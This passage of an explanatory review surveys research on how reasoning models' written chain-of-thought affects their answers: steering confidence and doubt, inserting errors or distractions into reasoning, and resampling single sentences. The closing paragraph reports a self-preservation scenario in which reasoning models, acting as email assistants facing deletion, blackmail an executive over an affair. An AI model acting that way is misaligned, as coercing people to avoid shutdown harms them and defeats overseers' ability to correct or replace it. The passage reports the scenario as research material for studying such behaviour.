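In *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three models with 32 billion parameters on mathematics, science and general knowledge. They looked for answer proposals, sentences that give an answer and after which the model could plausibly stop. If the baker's model writes "So 29 rolls are left", checks the multiplication and writes "Yes, the answer is 29", it has proposed the same answer twice.

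In 84% to 89% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but repeated it, proposing it 5 to 9 times on average. These figures leave out the 3% to 9% of runs without a final answer, which may include many where the model kept changing its answer. When the model went on reasoning after a proposal, its next word was "Wait", "But" or a similar word 52% to 62% of the time. Cheng and colleagues call this backtracking, even if the model then reaches the same answer again.

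To find a direction for confidence, they added an unfinished sentence after each proposal that asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. The confidence score was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. The direction was the average hidden state at the end of the added sentence for 100 high-confidence proposals, minus the average for 100 low-confidence ones.

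A direction built from proposals at similar positions in the run kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. This suggests that the original direction didn't only track how far the model had got, which was a possibility because confidence tends to rise during a run.

Adding the confidence direction at the last token of a proposal, scaled to the length of an average hidden state, lowered the probability that a backtracking word came next by 22 to 34 percentage points. Subtracting it raised that probability by 36 to 42 points.

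Cheng and colleagues then steered at every token after a proposal. The table shows the strengths they selected for each model. The length and proposal figures cover only the cases where the unsteered model kept reasoning, while the last two columns cover all 500 proposals tested per model.

| Model | Strength | Length (tokens) | Further proposals | Accuracy (points) | Answers that switched between right and wrong |
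|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +0.75 | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 | 3.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | −0.25 | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 | 2.7% |
| Qwen 3 32B | +0.25 | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 | 2.4% |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.25 | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 | 3.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +0.5 | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 | 3.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.1 | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 | 4.4% |

On average, raising confidence removed 4.2 proposals and about 1,300 tokens, and lowering it added 4.8 proposals and about 2,500 tokens. When the researchers continued from the same proposals without steering, 2.0% to 2.8% of answers switched between right and wrong compared with the original runs. Steering therefore changed only slightly more answers than continuing without it did.

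The accuracy changes are small partly because the researchers looked for steering strengths that kept accuracy close to normal. At a strength of −0.5, Qwen 3 32B lost 41 points of accuracy. Half of the tested proposals were also the last in their run, when the model had almost nothing left to write.

Steering toward confidence encourages the model to accept whatever answer it has just proposed, so we'd expect the answer to stay the same even without anchoring. Steering toward doubt is a better test because it gives the model more chances to change its answer. But it doesn't favour any other answer, and a model that repeats a correct calculation will usually get the same result.

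### Confident words and confident hidden states

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether confident wording has the same effect as a confident hidden state. They took proposals after which the model had backtracked and either changed the text or steered the last token, again with a steering vector as long as an average hidden state. Without either change, the model ended its reasoning within 128 tokens in only 3% to 11% of runs. The table gives the range across the three models, in percentage points.

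| Change | Reasoning ends within 128 tokens | Next word is a backtracking word |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal rewritten confidently | +3 to +15 | −6 to +1 |
| Neutral proposal added | +6 to +24 | −11 to +6 |
| Confident proposal added | +16 to +44 | −31 to −3 |
| Last token steered | +11 to +26 | −71 to −48 |

Steering changed the next word far more than adding a confident sentence did, but the added sentence ended the reasoning more often. Much of the sentence's effect came from repeating the answer, since a neutral sentence such as "So the answer is 29" had 39% to 67% of the effect of a confident one. The added sentence stays in the text and can affect every later token, whereas the steering acted at only one token. Repeating an answer in the text can therefore make a model more likely to settle on it, which anchoring would also predict.

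Changing the wording was less effective at making a model doubt an answer it was about to accept. Adding a hedged sentence to the final proposal had a large effect on only one of the three models, while steering the hidden state toward doubt worked in all three. Cheng and colleagues conclude that steering is more reliable overall.

### Removing doubt at paragraph breaks

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered the model by editing written descriptions of its hidden states. One model describes a hidden state in words, and a second, trained with the first, turns the description back into a hidden state. Vitenko took 35 paragraph breaks from one solution by Qwen3-1.7B, all just before the model expressed doubt, and edited the description for each break. The edit replaced the prediction of what would come next with a prediction that the solution would simply continue. The steering direction N is the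 average difference between the hidden states rebuilt from the edited and original descriptions.

During generation, the software changes the hidden state only at paragraph breaks in the reasoning:

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

N has length 1 and ‖h‖ is the length of the current hidden state, so at α = 1 the added vector is as long as the hidden state. That is large enough to turn the hidden state by 45 degrees if the two vectors are at right angles.

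To measure doubt, Vitenko counted paragraphs whose first sentence contained one of 13 English words or phrases, such as "Wait" or "Let me verify". An early test steered at every paragraph break. After the fifth paragraph, doubt appeared in about 40% of unsteered paragraphs and at most 0.5% of steered ones, and the effect was just as strong by the 50th paragraph. The main version, which leaves the first 256 tokens unsteered, removed about 90% of detected doubt. The count misses checking done without these words or in another language.

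The next table shows the effect on length and accuracy. The competition set has 128 problems.

| Questions | Model | Normal accuracy | Tokens saved | Accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-1.7B | 90.3% | 45.8% | −0.82 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-1.7B | 91.2% | 31.3% | −3.05 |
| Competition | Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0% | 14.1% | −7.0 |
| Competition | Qwen3-8B | 72.7% | 11.1% | −3.2 |
| Competition | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.6% | 11.6% | −5.4 |
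| Competition | Qwen3-235B-A22B | 83.4% | 22.5% | −5.6 |

The largest model has 235 billion parameters, far more than most models in steering experiments. Vitenko carried the direction over from the smallest model with a fitted linear map and tuned the strength for each model.

Asking the model to be concise can shorten its reasoning on easy questions without steering. On GSM8K, it cut token use by 35% and changed accuracy by only 0.09 points.

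Random vectors with the same length and timing are more informative about anchoring. On MATH-500, they made the text 5% to 8% longer and changed accuracy by at most 0.35 points. The model therefore tolerated very large undirected pushes, probably because they directly affected only paragraph breaks, not the digits and words it needed for its calculations.

### The same words with and without steering

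Steering also alters entries in the attention cache. To test how much these changes matter, Vitenko took 789 steered answers (1.93 million tokens) and ran the model over the same words twice, once with the steering repeated and once without steering. If a token does not directly follow a steered break, any difference in its probability between the two runs must come from the cache.

For those tokens, the median ratio of the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% of the ratios were between 0.8 and 1.2. The altered entries therefore had very little effect on later tokens once the words were fixed. If steering changed the rest of the answer, it did so mainly through the words it had caused the model to write.

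The answers averaged about 2,400 tokens, so the 0.9% whose probability changed by more than a fifth comes to about 22 tokens per answer. That could be enough to make the text diverge if the model were writing freely. Many of the other tokens may have been almost certain in both runs, which would keep their probability ratios near 1 even if the hidden states changed a good deal.

The tokens directly after a steered break were very different, with a median ratio of 793. A probability can't exceed 100%, so the unsteered model must have given at least half of these tokens a chance of about 0.13% or less. Even after reading text written under steering, it would usually have begun the next paragraph differently. This pull back toward its usual wording probably comes from training. It isn't anchoring, because it can't come from the steered text. The pull also suggests that the steering lasts because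 the software renews it at every paragraph break.

Vitenko steered after layer 20 of 28, which left the cache entries in the first 20 layers intact, so the result doesn't show that the cache can never carry steering.

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edited the cached keys and values of one prompt token in every layer, once, just before the model began to write. Responses from six ordinary models with up to 8 billion parameters became 1.8 to 4 times as long, while accuracy on GSM8K changed by less than 1.5 points. The edited cache may have influenced the model throughout the response, or it may have changed only the opening words, which then set the style for the rest. Running the same words with and without the edit would separate these explanations here too.

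### How much checking is redundant?

If a model has already solved the problem, removing its later checks won't change its answer, whether or not the text stabilises that answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found that eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters did a lot of this checking. On mathematics problems, the reasoning after the first proposed answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. More than 90% of the reconsiderations left the answer unchanged or replaced one correct form with another. The models also reconsidered more often on easier problems.

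Vitenko stopped Qwen3-1.7B before and after each expression of doubt and made it answer immediately. When the answer was right beforehand, it stayed the same 97% of the time. Overall, only 1.8% of these checks turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 1.2% did the reverse.

The checks matter more than these percentages suggest, because the model expressed doubt roughly 44 times per run. That works out to about 0.77 repairs and 0.52 new errors in each run. Most checks change nothing, but a typical run can still depend on one that does.

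In another experiment, Vitenko treated an answer as settled once the model had given it at four paragraph breaks in a row. On 387 questions, mostly grade-school problems that the model often failed, stopping at the settled answer gave 39.5% accuracy. Letting the model continue normally raised accuracy to 53.2%. Steering during the continuation cut the remaining reasoning by 75% and left accuracy at 53.0%, although a loss of about 3 points is within the uncertainty.

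The later reasoning was therefore useful, even though much of it could be cut. The answers weren't firmly fixed, since many changed after they appeared to have settled. But *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models often drift from an early correct answer to a wrong final one, mainly through errors in logic or in interpreting images.

### What hard problems reveal

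If steering away doubt mostly removes redundant checks, it should do little harm on easy problems and more on hard ones, where the first attempt is more likely to be wrong. The results on MATH-500 fit this well. Accuracy changed by 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 points across its five levels, from easiest to hardest. Goodfire's results also fit, since the models it studied often had the answer from the start on easy questions but needed the written reasoning on harder ones.

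A strong version of anchoring, in which the text stabilises the answer at every stage, doesn't predict such losses. A weaker version, in which the text stabilises an answer only once the model has proposed one, is still consistent with them, because the steering began after only 256 tokens. The model has often not proposed an answer to a competition problem by then, so the text may have no answer to stabilise.

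Cheng and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. Steering Olmo 3 32B toward confidence from the first token lowered its accuracy on a competition set from 80.8% to 75.8%. When steering began after 5,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 1.6 points. The reasoning already written might have protected the answer, but starting later also meant less steering, and with only 30 problems neither drop is clearly different from chance.

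The losses could also come from damage to the hidden states. With steering at full strength, Qwen3-1.7B switched into Chinese in 37% of its runs on competition problems. Banning doubt words at the start of paragraphs tests whether removing doubt is harmful by itself, because it suppresses doubt without editing the hidden states. With the ban, the 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 6.5 points on competition problems and the 8-billion-parameter model lost 2.6, close to the 7.0 and 3.2 points they lost with steering. This suggests that most of the loss from steering comes from suppressing doubt.

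However, preserving useful checks didn't restore accuracy. Vitenko trained a probe to predict when a check would repair an answer and turned off the steering at those points. This kept twice as many repairs as turning it off at random, but accuracy was 1 point lower, which could be due to chance. Steering had no clear effect on accuracy on the 322 GSM8K questions that included all of the model's earlier failures. The model normally got only 63% of these right, so difficulty alone doesn't determine whether removing doubt lowers accuracy.

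Redundant checking explains most of the stability in these experiments, but it can't explain why wrong answers persist. Cheng and colleagues looked at wrong proposals on questions where the model had also proposed the right answer, in the same run or another. Without steering, the model ended with the same wrong answer 72% to 80% of the time and reached the right one 16% to 17% of the time. With steering toward doubt, it reached the right answer only 18% or 19% of the time.

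The written reasoning may have kept the model from correcting these wrong answers, or the model may tend to make the same mistake whenever it sees the question. Comparing the recovery rate with the model's accuracy on fresh attempts at the same questions would help distinguish these explanations. If the model normally got 40% right but recovered only 16% of the time after a wrong proposal, the written reasoning would be the likely cause.

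## Damaging the written reasoning and letting the model continue

Researchers can also edit the reasoning text instead of the hidden states and let the model continue from there. The software processes the edited text from scratch, so the damage can affect later computation only through the words. This directly tests the third claim, that written text carries forward whatever it contains, right or wrong.

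### Seven changes to a model's own reasoning

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited reasoning text from nine open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They cut each model's correct reasoning 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through, deleted the rest and made one of seven changes. The same model then continued each edited text eight times, for a total of about 2.9 million continuations.

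In one problem, the model must find a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of it gives a number that is 12 less than nine times the original. The answer is 64, because 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The table shows an example of each change to the reasoning for this problem.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | The new number is 500 + 10a + b |
| Paraphrase of all the reasoning so far | "Hmm, let me break this down" becomes "Let's approach this" |
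| Random characters in the last step | "If I write a 5" becomes "If ;I wr{iteT a a5" |
| Wikipedia paragraph instead of the last step | A passage on slavery and the US Constitution |
| Wrong step | 500 plus the number is 12 less than nine times the number |
| False fact | Nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than that number with a 5 in front |
| Start of unrelated reasoning instead of the last step | How skewed data can bias machine learning |

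The "wrong" step in this example is correct, since it only restates the problem. An ordinary language model wrote these steps when told to make them wrong, and if it often wrote correct ones instead, the test is easier than it looks.

The main measure is majority robustness, the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. Most models scored close to perfect under most changes. But the measure is lenient, since a model with an 80% chance of reaching the right answer on each continuation would still score about 94%.

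The differences are larger in the share of all continuations that were correct, which the next table averages over the nine models. The last column gives the median change in reasoning length across models, excluding the inserted text.

| Change | Mathematics, cut at 10% | Mathematics, cut at 90% | Science, cut at 10% | Logic, cut at 10% | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | 96% | 99% | 89% | 94% | +6% |
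| Paraphrase | 86% | 96% | 77% | 89% | −37% |
| Random characters | 93% | 97% | 87% | 92% | +18% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 91% | 92% | 86% | 90% | +158% |
| Wrong step | 95% | 98% | 88% | 92% | +16% |
| False fact | 96% | 98% | 88% | 92% | +20% |
| Unrelated reasoning | 86% | 93% | 80% | 75% | +35% |

The experiment didn't include continuations of unedited reasoning, so the correct step is the closest available baseline. Compared with that baseline, a wrong step or a false fact lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. These models therefore rarely carried a single inserted error through to the answer.

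Unrelated reasoning did much more harm, especially on logic problems. The models may have treated it as a new task, because it begins with a phrase like "Okay, so I need to", which is also how they often start on a new question. EXAONE-Deep-32B was by far the most vulnerable. When its reasoning was cut at 10%, it solved 41% of the logic problems after unrelated reasoning and 99% after a wrong step.

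Changes usually did more harm when they came early in the reasoning. QwQ-32B was an exception. With a Wikipedia paragraph inserted, its accuracy on mathematics was 85% when the reasoning was cut at 10% and 77% when it was cut at 90%.

Larger models generally recovered more often. The smallest, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, solved 56% to 73% of the logic problems after changes at the 10% point. Von Recum and colleagues also inserted up to five wrong steps into the reasoning for logic problems, with a paragraph of the model's own text between them. As the number of wrong steps rose from one to five, accuracy fell from 63% to 46% for the smallest model, but only from 99.8% to 99.1% for QwQ-32B.

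Science had lower scores than mathematics under every change, but damage to the text may not be the main reason. Even after a correct step at the 90% point, 9% of the science continuations were wrong. The models had probably solved some of these problems by luck the first time.

### What "wait" does

The models often responded to a change in their reasoning with a word like "wait". After the Wikipedia paragraph, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B wrote that the passage was about slavery and the Civil War, while its problem was about a two-digit number. After the false fact, it wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the question. These responses resemble Llama-3.3-70B's restarts under steering, but here nothing interfered with the second attempt.

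Von Recum and colleagues had a language model label whether each of the 20 sentences after a change expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In unedited reasoning, it labelled 15% of sentences as expressing doubt. The rate rose sharply after irrelevant or wrong text and returned to normal within about five sentences. It was slightly higher in continuations that reached the right answer. These rates are rough, because in a separate test the labelling model flagged 12% of the sentences that expressed no doubt.

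R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also wrote "wait" after a correct step from another model, then checked the step and accepted it, so the word doesn't always mean the model has found a mistake.

Adding the word "Wait" after each change is a better test of whether doubt causes recovery. On logic problems with unrelated reasoning inserted 10% of the way through, this raised majority robustness by 20.5 points. It added at most about 1 point after wrong steps and false facts, though there was little room for improvement in those cases. Doubt therefore seems to help most when the model would otherwise continue on the wrong subject. This fits Vitenko's finding that steering the model away from doubt changed few answers on easier problems, since most checks in undamaged reasoning have no error to correct.

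### The harm from a faithful paraphrase

Paraphrasing the reasoning lowered accuracy in science more than any other change, even though a paraphrase that keeps the meaning should do almost no harm. In mathematics, it lowered accuracy about as much as unrelated reasoning did.

Some of the paraphrases may have left out content. GPT-5.1 compared 100 per subject with the originals and rated 93% equivalent in mathematics, 92% in logic and 98% in science. Lost content could therefore explain much of the harm in mathematics and logic, where accuracy was about 10 and 5 points lower than after a correct step, but it can't explain most of the 12-point gap in science.

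Von Recum and colleagues attribute the harm from paraphrasing to style. The paraphrased text contained less than half as much doubt as the original reasoning, and the models continued in the same confident style. Seven of the nine models wrote 22% to 62% less than before, so they may have stopped before catching their mistakes. However, Vitenko's small model lost much less accuracy on MATH-500 when steering removed its doubt, so missing doubt may explain only part of the harm. The paraphrase is also the only change that replaces the whole text instead of just the end.

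The harm varied a lot between models. When the reasoning was cut at 10%, the five models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs solved 78% to 86% of the mathematics problems after a paraphrase, while QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B solved more than 99%. Perhaps a model that learned to reason by imitating R1's text works less well when the text no longer looks like R1's. On logic, the smallest model did better after a paraphrase (73%) than after a correct step (65%), perhaps because the much larger model that wrote the paraphrase tidied up the smaller model's reasoning.

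This means that the written reasoning can pass on a way of working as well as facts and results. If a model has reasoned in a cautious style, that style may itself help protect the answer.

### The cost of recovery

Recovering can take a lot of extra text. A Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning 218% to 239% longer on average across the models, depending on the paragraph's position. Much of this average comes from two models, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (665%) and Phi-4-reasoning-plus (625%). Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote at least four times its original length after every kind of change, even a correct step, so its increase may have little to do with damage. The median increase after a Wikipedia paragraph was 158%.

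The extra length also suggests how models recover. If a model ignored its earlier reasoning and solved the problem again at its usual length, a cut at 10% would make the total 10% longer than the original, and the average increase over the five cut points would be 50%. After a wrong step the median increase was only 16%, so most models probably built on what they had already written, although a second solution could also be shorter than the first. After a Wikipedia paragraph, the models wrote far more than a fresh solution would normally need.

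### Recovery or a fresh solution?

The high recovery rates don't show that the earlier text protected the answer. Even the smallest model had solved every problem in the experiment, so most of the problems were probably easy for the larger models. If a model can solve a problem from scratch 98% of the time, it can ignore its damaged reasoning, start again and still appear to recover 98% of the time.

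Starting from correct reasoning also makes recovery more likely. Everything before the cut came from a solution that had worked, so it usually set up the problem properly. Models tend to make their own mistakes on problems they find hard, and they recover from those much less often. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that on a set of visual puzzles, reasoning models recovered from only 23% of detected failures, which was still two to three times the rate for ordinary models. Across the tasks studied, self-correction was associated with a recovery rate 39 points higher, though models may also correct themselves more on problems they can solve.

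*Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) similarly found that when a model's first reasoning step is wrong, its final answer is usually wrong too. A hard problem could cause both errors, so this doesn't prove that the first step caused the wrong answer. But it does mean that a high recovery rate after inserted errors is weak evidence of how models handle errors they make themselves.

Von Recum and colleagues also had models continue each other's damaged reasoning from the 30% point. This helps separate the value of the text from the ability of the model reading it. The table gives majority robustness.

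| Model that continued the reasoning | Written by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Written by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Written by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3% | 67.5% | 67.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 97.1% | 98.4% | 99.3% |

The model that continued the reasoning mattered far more than the model that started it. The smallest model gained less than 2 points when it started from QwQ-32B's reasoning instead of its own. Either the first 30% of a solution contains little that a weak model can use, or the difficult part usually comes later.

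To test for anchoring, an experimenter could use problems that a model usually gets wrong. After the experimenter damages its reasoning, an anchored model should tend to return to its usual wrong answer, while a stronger model solving the problem from scratch would often be right. To test a single model, the experimenter would have to compare its answers after the damage with its answers when given only the question and the damaged step.

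### How much intact text is needed?

When the reasoning was cut at 10%, the models had little text left to build on, but they still solved 95% of the mathematics problems after a wrong step. Recovery doesn't seem to require much intact text on problems within a model's ability.

Later changes may do less harm for reasons other than the amount of intact text. The model has less work left, and it may already have written the answer. Reasoning models recheck so much after first proposing an answer that a cut at 90% will often come after that proposal, and the model then only has to repeat what it wrote. Resampling from individual sentences can locate the important text more precisely than five cut points can.

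Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested whether models recover from a longer distraction, the first fifth of a model's reasoning about a different problem. They inserted it at the start of the reasoning or after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the original text. They used mathematics problems that all 15 models normally solved in eight attempts out of eight, which largely rules out lucky first solutions. Average accuracy fell to 74.9% on these problems and to 59.1% on a similar set of programming problems.

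The original question stayed in the input, and the models could solve it, but they didn't always return to it. Access to the question therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from the damaged reasoning.

Distraction at the start of the reasoning did the most harm, considerably more than at the 20% point. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the model's own reasoning, average accuracy rose above 83.5% for all but two of the models. That paragraph usually restates the question and rarely contains any real work on it.

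This is good evidence that a small amount of earlier text helps, because the model could already read the question in its input. But the opening paragraph can't protect an answer the model hasn't worked out yet. It probably keeps the model on the right question, much as on-topic text helped Llama-3.3-70B stay on topic under steering.

Larger models were not clearly more likely to recover. Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4% of the time, while AM-Thinking-32B, the best of the 15 models at mathematics, recovered only 33.4% of the time. Training seems to matter more. Small models that Li and Goyal trained on AM-Thinking-32B's correct solutions also recovered less often than those trained on two other models' solutions. Reinforcement learning then raised their recovery rates by 15 to 29 percentage points, perhaps because it exposes a model to its own failed attempts and rewards it for recovering from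 them.

### Errors in supplied solutions

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, found that inserted errors can do much more harm. They gave 13 models the first steps of a worked solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. The models of known size ranged from 3 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the rest were closed models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of five types of error, the researchers compared how accurately the models solved 100 problems from the original steps and from the altered ones.

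| Error type | Example | Average accuracy | Largest loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | 9 × 4 = 15 | 96.4% → 78.4% | 58 |
| Changed units | 240 minutes becomes 14,400 seconds | 94.8% → 86.2% | 33 |
| False claim by an authority | "The problem author thinks" that ¾ × 4,000 = −8,528 | 96.4% → 93.5% | 17 |
| Skipped steps | The text jumps to "Therefore, the answer is:" | 95.2% → 93.0% | 15 |
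| Extra steps | Remarks about the years in which people were born | 97.8% → 97.4% | 6 |

Wrong calculations hurt small models most. Accuracy fell from 80% to 22% for Ministral 3B, from 95% to 39% for Gemma 3 4B and from 96% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.2 lost 7 points and Qwen3 235B lost 3, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost nothing. In one case, the text contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o-mini halved 54 to get 27 instead of the correct 28. Given 40 − 7 = 89 in another problem, Gemini 3 Flash labelled it a typo and used 33.

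Aravindan and Kejriwal measure robustness as accuracy with the altered steps divided by accuracy with the original ones. For wrong calculations, this ratio rose by about 0.19 with each tenfold increase in model size. It rose by 0.065 for changed units and by 0.03 or less for the other types of alteration. These figures are approximate because the researchers had to guess the sizes of the closed models.

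Some of the smaller effects are hard to interpret. The conversions to other units were mathematically correct, and some questions didn't specify a unit, so an answer marked wrong could have been a correct answer given in seconds. The example with extra steps still contained the whole solution and its answer, which the model could copy.

The false claims sometimes led to wrong answers even when the model did not adopt them. In one problem, a person does 30 squats and adds 5 each day. After reading that the problem's author thinks 40 + 5 = 4, Ministral 8B treated the daily increase as growing by 5, and answered 60 instead of 45.

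### Why the two experiments disagree

A wrong step lowered the scores of von Recum and colleagues' models by about 1 or 2 points compared with a correct one, while a wrong calculation lowered those of Aravindan and Kejriwal's models by an average of 18. The most obvious difference between the experiments is where the text came from. In the first, a model continued its own reasoning, which it could treat as work in progress. In the second, it received someone else's partial solution, apparently as part of the user's message, since several models' answers mention "the partial solution". A model may have learned to rely on what a user provides, or may treat a request to finish a solution as a request to accept what is already there.

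However, the swaps between models suggest that authorship alone has little effect. QwQ-32B recovered from the smallest model's damaged reasoning 97.1% of the time and from its own 99.3% of the time. If the source of the text matters, the main factor may be whether the text appears as the model's reasoning or as user input.

The models also differed in training. After a wrong step at the 10% point, R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 92% of the competition problems. Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same architecture but was not trained to reason at length, solved 61% of much easier problems after a wrong calculation. Long reasoning gives a model more chances to notice an error, and its training may have rewarded it for noticing errors.

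A third difference is whether the correct value remains in the text. Von Recum and colleagues added wrong steps after correct reasoning, but Aravindan and Kejriwal's wrong calculations replaced a correct result that the next step needed. Their false claims left the correct equation in place and lowered average accuracy by only 3 points. An anchored model could behave this way, using the right number if it's still in the text and the wrong one otherwise. But the false claims were also worded differently from the wrong calculations, and some of the numbers were absurd enough to ignore.

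Nobody has yet varied these factors separately. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) uses a design between the two, which inserts an unhelpful thought at the start of the model's reasoning and lets the model continue freely. An experimenter could put the same wrong calculation into a model's own reasoning, another model's reasoning and the user's message, in each case once in place of the correct result and once after it. Running this on a reasoning model and an ordinary model with the same architecture would show how much of the difference comes from training.

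## Resampling, replacing and inserting single sentences

Resampling can show which sentences in the reasoning stabilise an answer. Researchers choose a sentence, delete it and everything after it, and have the model rewrite the rest many times. They then check whether the answers change and whether the deleted content reappears.

### The influence of one sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and colleagues resampled the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten competition mathematics problems, each of which the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect reasoning text per problem, averaging 144 sentences. For each sentence, they compared 100 continuations that kept it with 100 that started just before it, so that the model had to write something in its place.

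The model often replaces a sentence with a paraphrase, which reveals little about whether the original mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only the replacements that differed clearly in meaning, according to a similarity score. They then measured the shift in the final answers:

influence = Σ p(a) × log(p(a) / q(a))

Here q(a) is the share of continuations that end in answer a when the sentence stays, and p(a) is the share when a different sentence replaces it. The sum over all answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if replacing the sentence doesn't change these shares.

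Suppose the baker's model writes "I'll find the total first, then subtract the rolls sold." With this sentence, 90% of continuations answer 29 and 10% answer 27. Replacing it with a different sentence changes those shares to 60% and 40%. The sentence's influence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 with natural logarithms.

If 70 of the 100 replacements were paraphrases, and the model still answered 29 in 90% of the runs with those paraphrases, then without the filter the overall share of 29s would be 81% and the influence only 0.04. However, if only a few replacements differ in meaning, the filter leaves only a few runs for the estimate. The measure also doesn't show whether a sentence made correct answers more or less common, so a sentence that cut their share from 40% to 10% would score 0.31 too.

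Sentences that stated a plan, voiced doubt or changed course had more influence than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. The same pattern held in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Calculations had less influence partly because the plan usually led the model to do them anyway. When Bogdan and colleagues instead interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations changed the answer most.

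In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five base-16 digits of four bits each. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. The model's chance of reaching 19 fell steadily until its thirteenth sentence, which proposed converting the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer at that point would have missed the rise, because the model had written only a plan.

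Bogdan and colleagues also measured how a sentence raises or lowers the chance that a particular later sentence appears. In a problem about page numbers, the model missed a 4 and wrote a total of 187 fours instead of 188. Writing this total made the model 22 percentage points less likely to recheck the fours in the hundreds place later, while writing the next result, 187 − 98 = 89, made it 23 points more likely to do so. The check couldn't have found the error, because the missing 4 was in the units place.

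### Attention between sentences

Bogdan and colleagues used two other methods to study the model's internals. In one, they looked for "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads attended mostly to plans, doubts and checks, and hardly at all to calculations.

Removing receiver heads lowered accuracy more than removing other heads from the same layers, but the difference was clear only when the researchers removed 512 heads. Accuracy was 64% with all heads intact, 28% without the 512 strongest receiver heads, and 37% without 512 other heads. With 256 heads removed, the figures were 49% and 53%, too close to tell apart. The Qwen reasoning model focused more on its most-attended sentences than its base model did, by a factor of up to 1.8, but the Llama model showed no such difference. This only weakly supports the idea that training a model to reason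 increases anchoring.

The other method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions for later sentences change. In the binary problem, it linked the early wrong answer of 20 to the point where the model found a conflict with 19, and then to its explanation of the leading zero. The model used the wrong answer, which was still in the text, to find its mistake.

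Blocking and resampling were only weakly correlated, averaging 0.20 (0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart). They measure different things, because resampling also captures indirect effects. Blocking puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also points out that blocking removes only one sentence at a time. If two sentences both contain "48", blocking either one may seem to have little effect because the other remains.

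### Most sentences change little

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured whether each step raises or lowers the probability that the model ends with its original answer, and by how much, using 50 continuations from every point. They counted a step as consequential if there was strong evidence that it changed this probability by more than 10 percentage points.

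Only about 2% of steps passed this test when Qwen3-1.7B solved mathematics problems without its reasoning mode, and even fewer did in reasoning mode. It was hard to tell from a step's wording whether it mattered. In a geometry problem, a step suggesting an error in the problem setup had no effect, but a later step suggesting an error in the coordinates of point A raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

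Among responses with correct answers, steps expressing doubt were often consequential in both modes, as Bogdan and colleagues would predict. But in reasoning mode, calculations were also among the steps that were most often consequential. The results may disagree because one measure averages the shift over all sentences of a type, while the other counts large jumps.

Many answers didn't depend on any particular step. In 61% of responses in reasoning mode, the model was more likely than not to reach the right answer from every point in the response, compared with 24% without reasoning mode. In those responses, it could usually reach the answer by another route if a step was deleted.

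A necessary step can also score zero. If the baker's model always writes "4 trays of 12 make 48" at that point, deleting the sentence changes nothing, because the model writes it again.

### Content that grows back

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured how often a deleted sentence's content returns. They deleted a sentence and resampled from that point. If a similar sentence appeared anywhere in the new text, they resampled again from there, and they continued until the content stopped returning or they reached a set limit. The sentence's resilience score is the number of times its content returns. If the baker's model returns twice to its plan of finding the total first and then drops it, the plan scores 2.

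This is the most direct measure so far of a pull toward the default path, because it counts how often a model returns to what it would otherwise have written.

Macar and colleagues tested it on a scenario that Anthropic researchers devised. The model works as an email assistant at a fictional company and learns that an executive plans to wipe it at 5pm and that he is having an affair. Macar and colleagues collected 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models, the smallest with 32 billion parameters.

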